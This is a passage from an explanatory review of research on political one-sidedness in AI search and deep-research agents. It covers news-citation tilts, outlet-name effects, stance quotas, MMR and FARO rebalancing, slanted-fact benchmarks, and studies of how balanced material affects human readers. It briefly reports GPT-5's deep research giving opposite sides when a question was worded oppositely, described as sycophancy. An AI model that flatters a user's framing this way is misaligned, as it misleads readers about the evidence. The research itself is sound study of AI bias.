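Deep-research modes reduced one-sidedness somewhat. Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of debate questions, nearly always in a very confident tone, and its deep-research mode was both less one-sided and less confident. GPT-5 was 15 points less one-sided with deep research. Copilot's deep-research mode, however, was more one-sided than any of the ordinary search tools, though it was never overconfident.

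A report passes this test if it includes a single opposing statement. GPT-5's deep-research reports averaged 142 statements, yet in more than half of its reports on debate questions, one side had no supporting statements.

However, the questions invited one-sided reports. One of them was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which calls for reasons on only one side. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also show that GPT-5's deep research took opposite sides when the same debate was worded in opposite ways, which they call sycophancy. This resembles what happened to the agents with a wrong guess. Because the side depended on the wording, the high rates of one-sidedness don't show whether the products favor the left or the right. A neutrally worded question would probably get a more balanced report.

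Some of the scores also look strange. GPT-5's deep research scored exactly 87.5% on three of the eight measures and 12.5% on a fourth, which is unlikely for averages over hundreds of answers. Only 12.4% of the statements in Gemini's deep-research answers counted as relevant, or about three per answer, which is hard to believe. The automated judgments of whether a source supports a statement correlated only moderately (0.62) with human annotators' judgments. The differences between products are therefore less certain than the general finding that all of them often left out one side.

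### Which news outlets do AI search tools cite?

The audit of finished products measured the balance of answers, not of sources. Most of the evidence on sources concerns news, because researchers can look up an outlet's political rating. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed 366,087 citations from answers that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models gave to real users in the spring of 2025. Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets. The table shows how those news citations were distributed.

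| Provider | Left-leaning (%) | Center (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Share of top 20 outlets (%) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5 | 85.2 | 0.3 | 67.3 | 0.83 |
| Google | 26.3 | 72.8 | 0.8 | 31.9 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 23.6 | 75.2 | 1.2 | 28.5 | 0.77 |

Perplexity cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones, and OpenAI almost 50 times as often, although most citations went to center outlets. Reuters alone accounted for 23% of OpenAI's news citations. Because many outlets reprint agency reports, a long list of outlets may offer less variety than it seems to.

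Yang examined 1,534 cases in which a user chose between two answers that both cited news, and found no significant link between the choice and the outlets' political leaning or quality. Companies that train their products on user preferences therefore have little reason to correct a political tilt in the sources those products cite. But most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, so the results may not hold for contested topics.

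The Gini index measures how unequally the citations are spread:

*G* = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Here *n* is the number of outlets, *xᵢ* is the number of citations to outlet *i*, and *x̄* is the average per outlet. A score of 0 means every outlet gets the same number of citations, and a score near 1 means one outlet gets almost all of them. A high score doesn't necessarily mean narrow reading. An agent that cites two outlets ten times each scores 0, but if it adds eight more outlets and cites each once, its score rises to 0.51. This is why Perplexity scores higher than Google in the table despite relying less on its top 20 outlets. Perplexity cited 1,430 outlets, many of them only once or twice, while Google cited 881.

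These figures also need a baseline. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google News. Each model was asked daily for a week for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics. Google News returned about 20 different outlets per topic, while GPT returned 11, Claude 13 and Gemini 15. The gap for Gemini was not statistically significant, and only GPT had a significantly higher Gini index than Google News.

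Surprisingly, GPT and Claude returned outlets politically further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini returned outlets slightly further to the left. This doesn't contradict Yang. Earlier audits found that Google leans left, so the outlets a model returns can be to the right of those in Google News and still be left of center.

In a broader comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran 55,936 queries through six AI search tools and two ordinary search engines, Google and Bing. The AI tools cited fewer pages per answer (4.3 against 10.3) but spread their citations more evenly across websites. All eight leaned left on average, so at least some of the tilt probably comes from the web or from ordinary search rather than from language models.

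Telling a model about the user's politics seems to make little difference to its sources. Minici and colleagues repeated their test with readers described as left-wing or right-wing and found no significant change in the outlets. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) found no consistent effect of the user's ideology on citations across three models and two countries. Asking a question that presupposes its answer looks like a bigger risk than mentioning the user's party.

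### How outlets get their political ratings

All these tilts depend on how the outlets were rated. Yang used a score based on each outlet's audience. Its creators matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to voter registrations and recorded which sites the users shared. The score runs from −1, for a site shared only by Democrats, to +1, for a site shared only by Republicans. Yang counted everything between −0.33 and 0.33 as center.

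This produces some odd labels. *The New York Times*, CNN and *The Guardian* are center, while the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian news site RBC are left-leaning. Few American voters share RBC, so their shares are weak evidence of its politics. If Yang had set the cutoff closer to zero, more well-known American outlets might have been labeled left-leaning, and the tilt would have looked larger.

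Other ratings rely on editorial judgment. Media Bias/Fact Check, which Minici et al. and Zhang et al. used, places outlets on a scale from extreme left to extreme right and rates their factual accuracy separately. AllSides, a news aggregator, uses five categories from left to right.

Raters disagree about quality too. In the comparison with Google News, Media Bias/Fact Check rated Claude's outlets slightly less factual, but a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain rated them more reliable. Al Jazeera counts as high-quality in Yang's data, but Siskind (2026) classes it as state-aligned propaganda in *AI-Amplified Narratives*, a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank.

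A rating for an outlet can't show the slant of a particular article. A right-leaning paper may publish a neutral report on a court ruling, and a left-leaning one may publish an essay by a gun owner. An agent could cite only center outlets and take from each the paragraph that favors gun control. The ratings also don't cover most of what agents cite, since 91% of the citations in Yang's data went to sites other than news outlets. For a report on gun laws, journal articles and advocacy groups' briefings may matter more than newspapers. None of these audits measured the share of partisan words on each side in the agent's context, which a balance rule for reading would need.

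### Does the outlet's name or the article drive the citation?

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, tested the citing stage on its own. They collected 1,340 pairs of news articles from 2024, each pair covering the same event, with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet according to AllSides. A model received a question and both articles, in both orders, and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers scored its preference as

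*CPI* = (*left citations* − *right citations*) / (*left citations* + *right citations*) × 100.

All five models cited the left-leaning outlets more often, with scores from 5.0 to 10.6. GPT-4o's score of 9.2 means about 55 of every 100 citations went to those outlets. Ordinary retrieval systems scored close to zero.

The researchers then removed the outlets' names, and most of the preference disappeared. When they swapped the names and left the articles unchanged, the preference nearly reversed. The models were mainly responding to the name. Asking them to be unbiased didn't help, and in nearly all cases it strengthened the preference for left-leaning outlets.

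Dai and colleagues add that models struggle to recognize political slant from text. GPT-4o identified an article's leaning correctly 64% of the time from the text alone and almost always from the outlet's name. But the test labeled each article with its outlet's leaning, so a neutral report in a right-leaning outlet counted as "right", which no reader could work out from the text. The low score may mean only that many of the articles weren't very slanted.

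The newer paper *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) supports the main result. It tested 12 models on pairs of stories with the same content but different outlet names, and several models consistently chose some outlets over others. Instructions to ignore the source mostly failed here too. The models in both studies are small or old by current standards, but within each study the larger ones had stronger preferences, so there is no particular reason to think the problem has gone away.

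### Is the left tilt bias, open pages or better sources?

The name-swapping test is the best evidence that models themselves favor left-leaning outlets. Two other papers offer weaker support. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), ChatGPT and Claude were given a list of ten outlets and mostly cited *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN, and rarely Fox News or the *New York Post*. Gemini hardly used the list. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023) had nine older models rate the credibility of more than 7,000 news sites, and found that their ratings leaned liberal and agreed only moderately with those of experts.

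But the preference that Dai and colleagues measured is far too small to explain the whole imbalance. A model that gives 55% of its citations to the left when it has one article from each side will not produce a ratio of 20 to 1. The test may understate the preference, since the model was free to cite both articles. Even so, most of the imbalance probably arises earlier, in what the search returns and what the agent opens.

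In a memo, Siskind blames the imbalance on access, because many leading newspapers charge readers or block AI crawlers, while state-aligned outlets are free. In Siskind's test, 57% of the answers that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave about three international conflicts cited state-aligned media. Claude cited the pro-Kremlin Pravda network for casualty figures in Ukraine, although Pravda didn't appear in the first 100 Google results for the same question. But about two-thirds of the test questions used deliberately biased wording, and Siskind doesn't compare open outlets with closed ones of similar standing.

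Open access is also a poor explanation for a left tilt. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles, and Minici and colleagues found the paper far less often in all three models' results than in Google News. Losing a prominent left-leaning paper should push citations to the right, which may partly explain why GPT and Claude ended up to the right of Google News. Paywalls also don't exclude every outlet, since the *Financial Times*, which charges readers, was the third most cited news source in OpenAI's answers. A licensing deal could explain that. If so, the supply of pages depends on contracts that users don't see.

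The tilt could also reflect differences in quality between outlets. Among the news citations in Yang's data that had a quality rating, between 90% and 96% went to high-quality outlets. If right-leaning outlets get low ratings more often, an agent that avoids low-quality sources will cite fewer right-leaning ones. A publisher's name can also be a sensible guide to quality, and an agent that can't check a reporter's facts has good reason to consider it. Khan and colleagues found that models chose *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision.

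Source quality doesn't seem to fully explain one-sided citation, at least in the similar case of Wikipedia. *Wikipedia's news sources show a moderate liberal leaning* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of the outlets Wikipedia cites, in which the liberal lean remained after the researchers adjusted for reliability. But the reliability ratings may themselves favor one side, in which case adjusting for them would hide part of the bias.

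A better test would pair left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that several raters consider equally reliable and that are equally open to AI crawlers, then swap the outlets' names on the same articles. If the models' preference disappeared, that would mean they had been using names as a guide to quality, and a rule requiring equal citations from left and right could make an agent's sources worse. The preference would be much harder to defend if it remained.

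## Does giving an agent both sides correct the slant?

In most tests, giving a model documents from both sides makes its answers less slanted, but a model with a strong leaning keeps some of it. The tests used short documents and mostly short answers, so they are only a rough guide to research agents, which read far more and write long reports.

### How would a balance rule work?

An agent can balance only what its searches find, so one approach is to search with opposing queries. *WARP* (2026) describes a system that reports what a group of people, such as sellers, think about something. It searches separately for sellers' positive experiences, their biggest complaints and the factual information they share, and so finds documents that an ordinary search would rank low. For permit laws, an agent could search for evidence that they save lives, evidence that they don't, and descriptions of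 what they require.

The agent must then choose which results to read. A stance quota reserves places for each side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, built a filter that passes five documents to the model: two for, two against and one neutral. A small classifier labels the stance of the 20 highest-ranked results, and the filter takes the best-ranked documents with each label. If one side is short, the filter searches down to the 50th result. If it still finds too few, it fills the empty places with the highest-ranked remaining documents, whatever their stance. An agent with this filter could therefore still read five documents from one side, and a rule would need to make it disclose that.

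Another method reranks the results to make them more varied. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed maximal marginal relevance (MMR) as a way to reduce repetition. At each step, the system picks the document *d* with the highest score:

*score*(*d*) = *λ* × *Sim*(*d*, *q*) − (1 − *λ*) × max *Sim*(*d*, *dⱼ*)

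*Sim*(*d*, *q*) is the document's similarity to the question, used as a measure of its relevance. The last term is its similarity to the most similar document already chosen. The weight *λ* runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value gives more weight to variety and less to relevance.

Suppose an agent is studying permit laws with *λ* = 0.5 and has four results. The numbers here are invented.

| Document | Side | Relevance | Similarity to the study | Score for second place |
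|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study that finds fewer homicides | For | 0.90 | – | Chosen first |
| News report on the study | For | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.035 |
| Police chief's opinion article | For | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Critique of the study | Against | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The agent picks the study first because it is the most relevant. MMR rightly filters out the news report as a near copy, but then ranks the police chief above the critique, because a critique shares much of its vocabulary with the work it criticizes. After two documents, the agent has read nothing against permit laws. With a quota of one document per side, it would have picked the critique.

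A system can also rerank articles directly by political leaning. *PRISM* (2025) describes a way to do this for news, and measures diversity as the average difference in political rating between pairs of articles. More diversity generally meant less relevant results. The measure is also highest when half the articles come from each extreme, so a balance rule that required an agent to maximize it would make the agent skip moderate sources.

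### Does a quota work better than variety?

Yang and colleagues compared these methods on 210 contested questions. They slanted the document collection by adding factual documents that all favored one side, until these made up about 19% of the debate documents on an average topic. Claude Opus 4.8 read five documents and answered in three to five sentences. Another model scored each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the table gives the averages.

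| How the system chose five documents | Added documents were for | Added documents were against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five results | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five results, with a warning | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Random five from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| MMR | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Stance quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Stance quota, with a warning | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The warning told the model that its documents might be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. The warning alone helped little, because a model can't weigh evidence it doesn't have. Most of the improvement came from the quota.

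When the added documents argued against, MMR let slightly fewer of them through than the quota did (0.90 per question, compared with 0.99), but the answers leaned further against with MMR. So the slant can't depend only on the number of slanted documents, and the presence of opposing documents probably matters too. When the added documents argued for, the difference between MMR and the quota was small enough to be due to chance.

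The quota and warning also worked on four other recent models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot. When the added documents supported the position, the average lean fell to about 0.05, from a range of 0.32 to 0.50. When they opposed it, the remaining lean was too small to distinguish from zero.

An average stance near zero doesn't show that individual answers were balanced, however. A system that argued firmly for one side on 105 questions and firmly against it on the other 105 would score zero, as would one that gave 210 neutral answers. A test without the added documents provides more useful evidence. The average stance was already close to zero, and the quota and warning barely changed it. But another model's rating of how well the answers covered the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, with no detectable loss of accuracy. This suggests a quota could improve ordinary answers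 too.

Labeling is a weak point because the classifier gave the wrong stance to almost a tenth of the added documents, mostly by confusing "for" with "against". On 23% to 30% of the questions, at least one of the five chosen documents had the wrong label. A single mislabeled document can give one side three of the five places while the records show two for each side. When the added documents were "against" and the system used the quota alone, answers to questions with a mislabeled document leaned toward the added documents by 0.14, while answers to the other questions leaned slightly away from them.

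The collection also included ProCon's material on both sides of each debate. An agent searching the open web may find much less on one side, or find only bad material there.

### How much can one opposing argument do?

Triedman and Shmatikov varied the mix of arguments directly. They took 107 issues from ProCon, with 517 arguments for and 498 against. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues, and four others answered questions on ten issues that had strongly divided the first five. Each model had to pick a side 15 times for each of six neutral wordings of the question. The researchers tested each model with no arguments, with arguments from one side only, with a three-to-one mix and with equal numbers from each side.

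When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether historic statues should come down. It always supported removal when it read only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when it read only arguments against. With three arguments for and one against, it still supported removal 93.3% of the time. With three against and one for, it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time. A single dissenting argument had a much larger effect when it favored removal than when it opposed removal.

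The largest shift was on the Affordable Care Act, the US health-care law. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the law, it judged the law's effects negative every time. When the reading included one favorable argument, it did so 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument shifted answers by more than half on at least one issue.

These results are encouraging for a balance rule, because a little opposing material can undo the effect of one-sided reading. But it is strange that one argument outweighed three so heavily. Llama may have already favored the law and needed only one argument to return to that view, or models may judge the strength of arguments poorly. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models strong and weak arguments on each side of two policy questions. Most of the models did not consistently rate the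 side with the strong argument higher. If that is typical, presenting an equal number of arguments from each side could give a weak case more influence than it deserves.

Arguments occasionally backfired. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 percentage points more favorable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one. This seems unusual, since Cisneros-Velarde found that one-sided arguments for a claim never increased the number of negative answers.

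### What happens when the model starts with a strong opinion?

In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before reading anything. A firm answer may be justified on some of these issues, such as climate change. Triedman and Shmatikov don't report separately how equal numbers of arguments for each side affected these 222 combinations.

Their overall "open-mindedness" score doesn't provide the missing information. Their written definition compares how often a model gave its most common answer before reading with how often it gave its most common answer afterward, and counts the difference only if the answer flipped. A model that went from unanimous support to unanimous opposition would score zero, because both shares are 100%. Their worked example uses a different calculation, so it is unclear what the published scores measure.

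Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time when it had no arguments to read, but it stopped refusing when given equal numbers of arguments from each side. Balanced material can therefore lead a model to take a side when it would otherwise have stayed neutral.

*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on strong opinions, though only for four small open models from 2024. The models answered 200 political questions by choosing between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The documents they were given came from a collection with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements. A score of −1 means every answer leaned left, +1 means every answer leaned right, and refusals count as zero. The last two columns show results with a correction method called FARO.

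| Model | No documents | Five documents | Five documents chosen by FARO | Relevance with FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.720 | −0.250 | +0.040 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.100 | −0.135 | −0.130 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.225 | −0.365 | +0.080 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.800 | −0.420 | −0.040 | 0.877 |

Documents from an evenly split collection weakened the left lean of all four models but didn't remove it. With five documents, the share of left-leaning answers fell from 90% to 71% for Qwen and from 86% to about 63% for Llama. Among the questions the models answered, it fell from 83% to 69% for Mistral and from 95% to 60% for Gemma. Mistral and Gemma's left-leaning share of all questions rose, but only because they refused far less often once they had documents. Part of the remaining lean may come from the search tool, whose top results were slightly more often liberal than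 conservative.

To correct this, Zhao and colleagues first measured how strongly each model follows its documents. They varied the political mix at each position in the list, recorded the answers, and fitted a formula:

*R* = *w*₁*E*₁ + … + *wₖEₖ* + *L*

Here *R* is the lean of the answers, *E*₁ is the average lean of the documents in the first position, and *w*₁ is the model's sensitivity to that position. *L* is the lean that remains when the documents are even. On the political questions, the formula predicted the results of new mixes of documents well. The weights differed between models. Llama and Gemma followed the first documents most, so for them, an equal number of documents from each side isn't balanced if one side always comes first.

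FARO uses the formula to find the most relevant documents that should keep *R* between −0.1 and +0.1. Suppose a model reads one document per question, with *w* = 0.6 and *L* = −0.3. To balance the answers by bringing *R* to zero, *E* must be 0.5, so 75% of the documents must be conservative, rather than half.

FARO worked for Llama and Mistral, and for Qwen except with two documents, where it overshot to +0.14. It failed for Gemma. The formula apparently predicted that Gemma's answers were already close enough to even, so FARO kept the most relevant documents and changed almost nothing.

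Correcting the slant made the documents FARO chose less relevant. A relevance score of 1 means that FARO kept the five most relevant of 20 candidates, and 0 means that it chose the five least relevant. Scores fell most for Qwen and Mistral, which needed the most correction. Losses were often larger in a parallel test on gender, where most of the available biographies were of men. If one side has written little about a topic, balance will probably require using less relevant documents.

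The task was also artificial. Each document was a single political statement, and the model was told to choose an answer based on the documents. A research agent writing about guns has more freedom to bring in its own view.

### Which slanted facts reach the answer?

An answer can be slanted by the facts it includes, even if it doesn't take a side. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PoliFrameQA to measure this. The test has 1,907 questions, each with a left-leaning, a center and a right-leaning news article on the same event. Any one of the three articles is enough to answer the question.

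GPT-4o-Mini first wrote an answer from each article separately, and the researchers' software split these answers into about 71,400 single facts. Around 47,000 appeared in more than one side's answer. Of the rest, the software classed about 19,200 as neutral and 5,200 as slanted. A slanted fact may be true, but including or stressing it could sway the reader's interpretation.

The models under test then read all three articles and wrote one answer. Lai and colleagues scored it with three measures:

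- Coverage = neutral facts the answer includes / all neutral facts available
- BiasRatio = slanted facts in the answer / all facts in the answer
- SBias for one side = that side's slanted facts in the answer / all of that side's slanted facts

Suppose the left-leaning article supplies four slanted facts and the right-leaning one supplies two. An answer with 20 facts includes two slanted facts from each article. Its BiasRatio is 0.20, and its SBias is 0.5 for the left and 1.0 for the right. The answer is balanced by a simple count of slanted facts but favors the right by SBias.

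GPT-4o-Mini had the highest Coverage of the five models in the main test (0.587) and also the highest BiasRatio. Llama 2 7B had the lowest BiasRatio (0.076), but its Coverage was 11 percentage points lower than GPT-4o-Mini's. Lai and colleagues exclude GPT-4o-Mini from the comparison of sides because it wrote the reference answers. The other four models reproduced a larger share of the right's slanted facts than of the center's, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. The difference between left and center ranged from −1.3 to +4.1 points.

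Lai and colleagues conclude that models selectively amplify some sides' slant. The evidence for a consistent political direction is weak, because no single model had a statistically significant gap between right and center. Several newer models reproduced the center's slanted facts most often. Larger models did no better, and in two families, a model about ten times larger reproduced more of every side's slanted facts.

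The labels are also uncertain, so a gap of one to three points between sides means little. Five people judged whether 594 of the facts were slanted, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The software that labeled the rest agreed with the human consensus about equally well (0.45).

Lai and colleagues also tried four corrections on two older models. Two of the corrections changed only the prompt. One prompt explained what left, center and right reporting look like and asked for balance, and the other briefly asked for neutrality. The other two corrections, RLHF and DPO, trained the model on pairs of more and less biased answers.

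| Model | Correction | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias left | SBias right | SBias center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.579 | 0.517 |
| Llama 2 7B | Explain the sides | 0.437 | 0.070 | 0.590 | 0.552 | 0.526 |
| Llama 2 7B | Ask for neutrality | 0.437 | 0.067 | 0.589 | 0.586 | 0.553 |
| Llama 2 7B | RLHF | 0.404 | 0.064 | 0.577 | 0.623 | 0.667 |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.574 | 0.609 | 0.627 |
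| Qwen2 7B | None | 0.540 | 0.100 | 0.598 | 0.596 | 0.610 |
| Qwen2 7B | Explain the sides | 0.448 | 0.071 | 0.578 | 0.576 | 0.564 |
| Qwen2 7B | Ask for neutrality | 0.428 | 0.067 | 0.620 | 0.572 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2 7B | DPO | 0.206 | 0.024 | 0.635 | 0.655 | 0.692 |

Every correction lowered both BiasRatio and Coverage. Lai and colleagues conclude that the methods worked largely by shortening the answers and did little to filter out slanted facts. DPO is the clearest case, since it cut Coverage by about half or more.

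But the reported numbers are inconsistent. BiasRatio is the share of an answer's facts that are slanted, so shortening an answer doesn't by itself lower it. If an answer has fewer facts and a smaller share of them are slanted, it must contain fewer slanted facts. Yet the models reportedly reproduced more of each side's slanted facts after DPO than before. The loss of neutral information looks real, but the claim that the methods failed to filter out slant depends on SBias figures that are hard to believe.

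PoliFrameQA also can't show how much balanced reading helps, because every model read all three sides. It does show that answers based on balanced reading still contain slanted facts. Such answers may be what a balance rule should produce, if the slanted facts come from each side in fair proportion.

### Do benchmarks reward balanced reports?

Developers tend to improve what benchmarks measure, and benchmarks for research reports mostly don't measure balance. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) proposes scores for quality, redundancy and factuality. *DEER* (2025) compares report benchmarks and describes criteria such as coverage, depth, presentation and citation accuracy. A report could score well on all of these and still favor one side if graders don't count opposing views as part of coverage. The audit of finished products by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues is an exception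 because it counts one-sided answers.

*Super Research* (Dong, You and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 300 difficult questions, with a map of the evidence for each one built by experts and models. Its Objectivity Score measures whether a report's confidence and its division of evidence match how disputed each point is on the map. This standard is closer to due weight than to equal shares. The 12 systems tested scored between 30 and 37 out of 100.

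The results from Dong and colleagues don't support the trade-off they see between objectivity and usefulness. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research ranked first of the 12 agents on both measures. Dong and colleagues describe two OpenAI research agents, based on o3 and o4-mini, as giving safe and general summaries that were objective but not very useful, yet those agents ranked ninth and tenth for objectivity. On this evidence, a requirement for balance need not make reports vague. But the benchmark covers specialist topics, such as how to activate immune cells against tumors without causing autoimmune disease. Disputes there are mainly about evidence, so the results may not apply to the value-laden parts of gun control.

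### Balanced reading or a balanced answer?

A model with a strong leaning may need unbalanced reading to give balanced answers. If Qwen reads equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, its answers lean left. To get even answers, FARO has to give it more conservative statements than liberal ones. An inspector who counted documents would then find the agent in breach of a rule on balanced reading, even though its answers would satisfy an inspector who scored them.

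A rule on what agents read is simpler than a rule on their answers, because the same quota can apply to every model. A rule on answers needs separate measurements for each model, which developers would have to repeat with every new version. It also needs a target, such as the even split between left-leaning and right-leaning answers that Zhao and colleagues used. They note that this target suits only questions designed for it. An even split could be wrong for a question such as whether permit laws reduce homicides.

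The best argument for a reading quota is that it worked on five recent models, improved coverage of the arguments, and didn't require anyone to decide the correct answer. But the tests involved only a single search followed by a short answer. A research agent searches repeatedly and often writes from notes, so it could meet the quota and still leave out one side's arguments when it condenses the documents. None of these experiments applied a quota to such an agent and then scored its report for balance.

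None of them tested long reading from both sides either, and it would be risky to assume that opposite influences cancel out. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, Grok 4 moved an average of 37 points after conservative books and hardly at all after progressive ones. If those effects add up, equal reading would leave Grok well to the right of where it started. But they may not, since a model with both Kirk and Rawls in its context could use each to criticize the other. Researchers could settle this by giving a model 40,000 words of each author, in both orders, and comparing its answers with those it gives after 80,000 words of either one or of a neutral text.

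## What does balanced material do to human readers, and when does it mislead them?

A balance rule is meant to serve the report's readers, so its effect on them matters at least as much as its effect on the model. In experiments, when people searched in one-sided terms, showing them broader results changed what they came to believe. But experiments also found that where experts mostly agree, showing readers a comment from each side makes them think the experts are more divided than they are.

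### Searching for what one already believes

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the first, 768 people gave their views on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and then wrote the search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way. These tended to lean toward what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm their belief, so most seem to slant their searches without meaning to.

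The researchers then gave 1,658 people opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", and asked for their beliefs afterward. On all six topics, beliefs differed in the direction of the search. The gap ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and by convention a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The search results caused the gap, not the search terms alone. When 251 people saw the same page of results, their beliefs were the same whichever search they thought had produced it. The results also affected behavior. Among 346 Dutch students, 52% of those who looked up caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink, compared with 36% of those who looked up its risks.

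In another study, people typed their own question about a food, and the search engine secretly returned results about either its benefits or its risks. The two groups found their results equally useful and relevant, so they didn't seem to notice the slant, but those who saw benefits rated the food healthier (4.30 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale). The paper gives this effect as 1.97 standard deviations, though its other figures imply about 0.35. The user of a research agent is in much the same position, because a one-sided report can look complete.

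Leung and Urminsky also showed people ChatGPT's answers to opposite questions. The answers mentioned the other side. For instance, one on caffeine's benefits warned of insomnia and restlessness. Readers' beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which answer they read. The gap for nuclear energy was much smaller than with Google, so the caveats may have helped, but the gap for crime was larger. A report needs only one opposing statement to pass Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' test of one-sidedness, and such a report could still sway its readers a good deal.

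### Asking people to search better, or showing them more

Asking people to correct for their own searches worked only partly. In one study, 130 people searched for caffeine's health effects, and half then searched again. The final beliefs of those who searched twice stayed at least as close to their original beliefs as did those of people who searched once. In another study, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks, and half considered how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. Beliefs after the two searches differed by 0.87 points in this half and by 1.67 points in the other.

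Leung and Urminsky emphasize that the gap remained, but roughly halving it with one question is a respectable result. Neither study told people to look for the other side. That instruction worked well on two of the agents Xiao and Yu tested, and it would be easy to try on people.

The researchers had more success when they changed what people saw. The table shows average beliefs afterward, with higher numbers more positive. The last column is calculated from the paper's test statistics.

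| What the broader group saw | Topic | Narrower material | Broader material | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results for both sides | Age and thinking ability | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.42 |
| Their own results, alternating with broader ones | Caffeine | 4.22 | 4.72 | 0.31 |
| A chatbot answer covering several perspectives | Age and thinking ability | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.39 |

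In all three studies, people found the broader material about as useful and relevant as the narrower material. On this evidence, a company could broaden its agent's answers without annoying its users.

Leung and Urminsky call the change "belief updating", but they didn't measure whether the new beliefs were more accurate. Broader search results made people more positive about thinking ability in old age, which would be a mistake if the evidence mostly showed decline. People also kept much of their prior beliefs. Among those who used their own search terms, a one-point difference in belief beforehand predicted a 0.64-point difference afterward, compared with 0.55 points when everyone had to search for both benefits and risks.

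Caffeine is also an easy case. Leung and Urminsky chose it partly because people's views on it change easily, and they left President Biden out of the question about age to keep partisanship from interfering. They point out that readers may ignore the broader material on subjects where they resist changing their minds. In a classic experiment on capital punishment, people who saw mixed evidence mostly accepted the data that supported their own side.

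### Why did a more mixed Facebook feed change nothing?

In a much larger experiment on politics, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 American users around the 2020 presidential election. For about half of these users, Facebook ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feed for three months. Meta employees worked on the study, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

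Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw, a cut of about a third. This had no detectable effect on any of the eight main measures of political attitudes, which included hostility toward the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, on votes and opinions of candidates, was less precise and leaned slightly toward more partisan choices. The researchers also found no effects in the subgroups they checked, such as strong partisans and people with little political knowledge.

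Part of the explanation may be that the change was smaller than it sounds. Most of what people see on Facebook isn't political. The control group saw about 267 items a day. If about 7% of those were political, as for the typical American user, and just over half of the political posts came from like-minded sources, then cutting posts from those sources by a third would remove three or four political posts a day. People also get news from television, friends and other websites.

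Sources on neither side filled most of the gap. Their share rose by 10.3 percentage points, while the share from sources on the other side rose by 7.2. Users also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw. Nyhan and colleagues add that showing people more like-minded material might have had more effect, but they chose not to test this for ethical reasons.

### How long does the effect of one article last?

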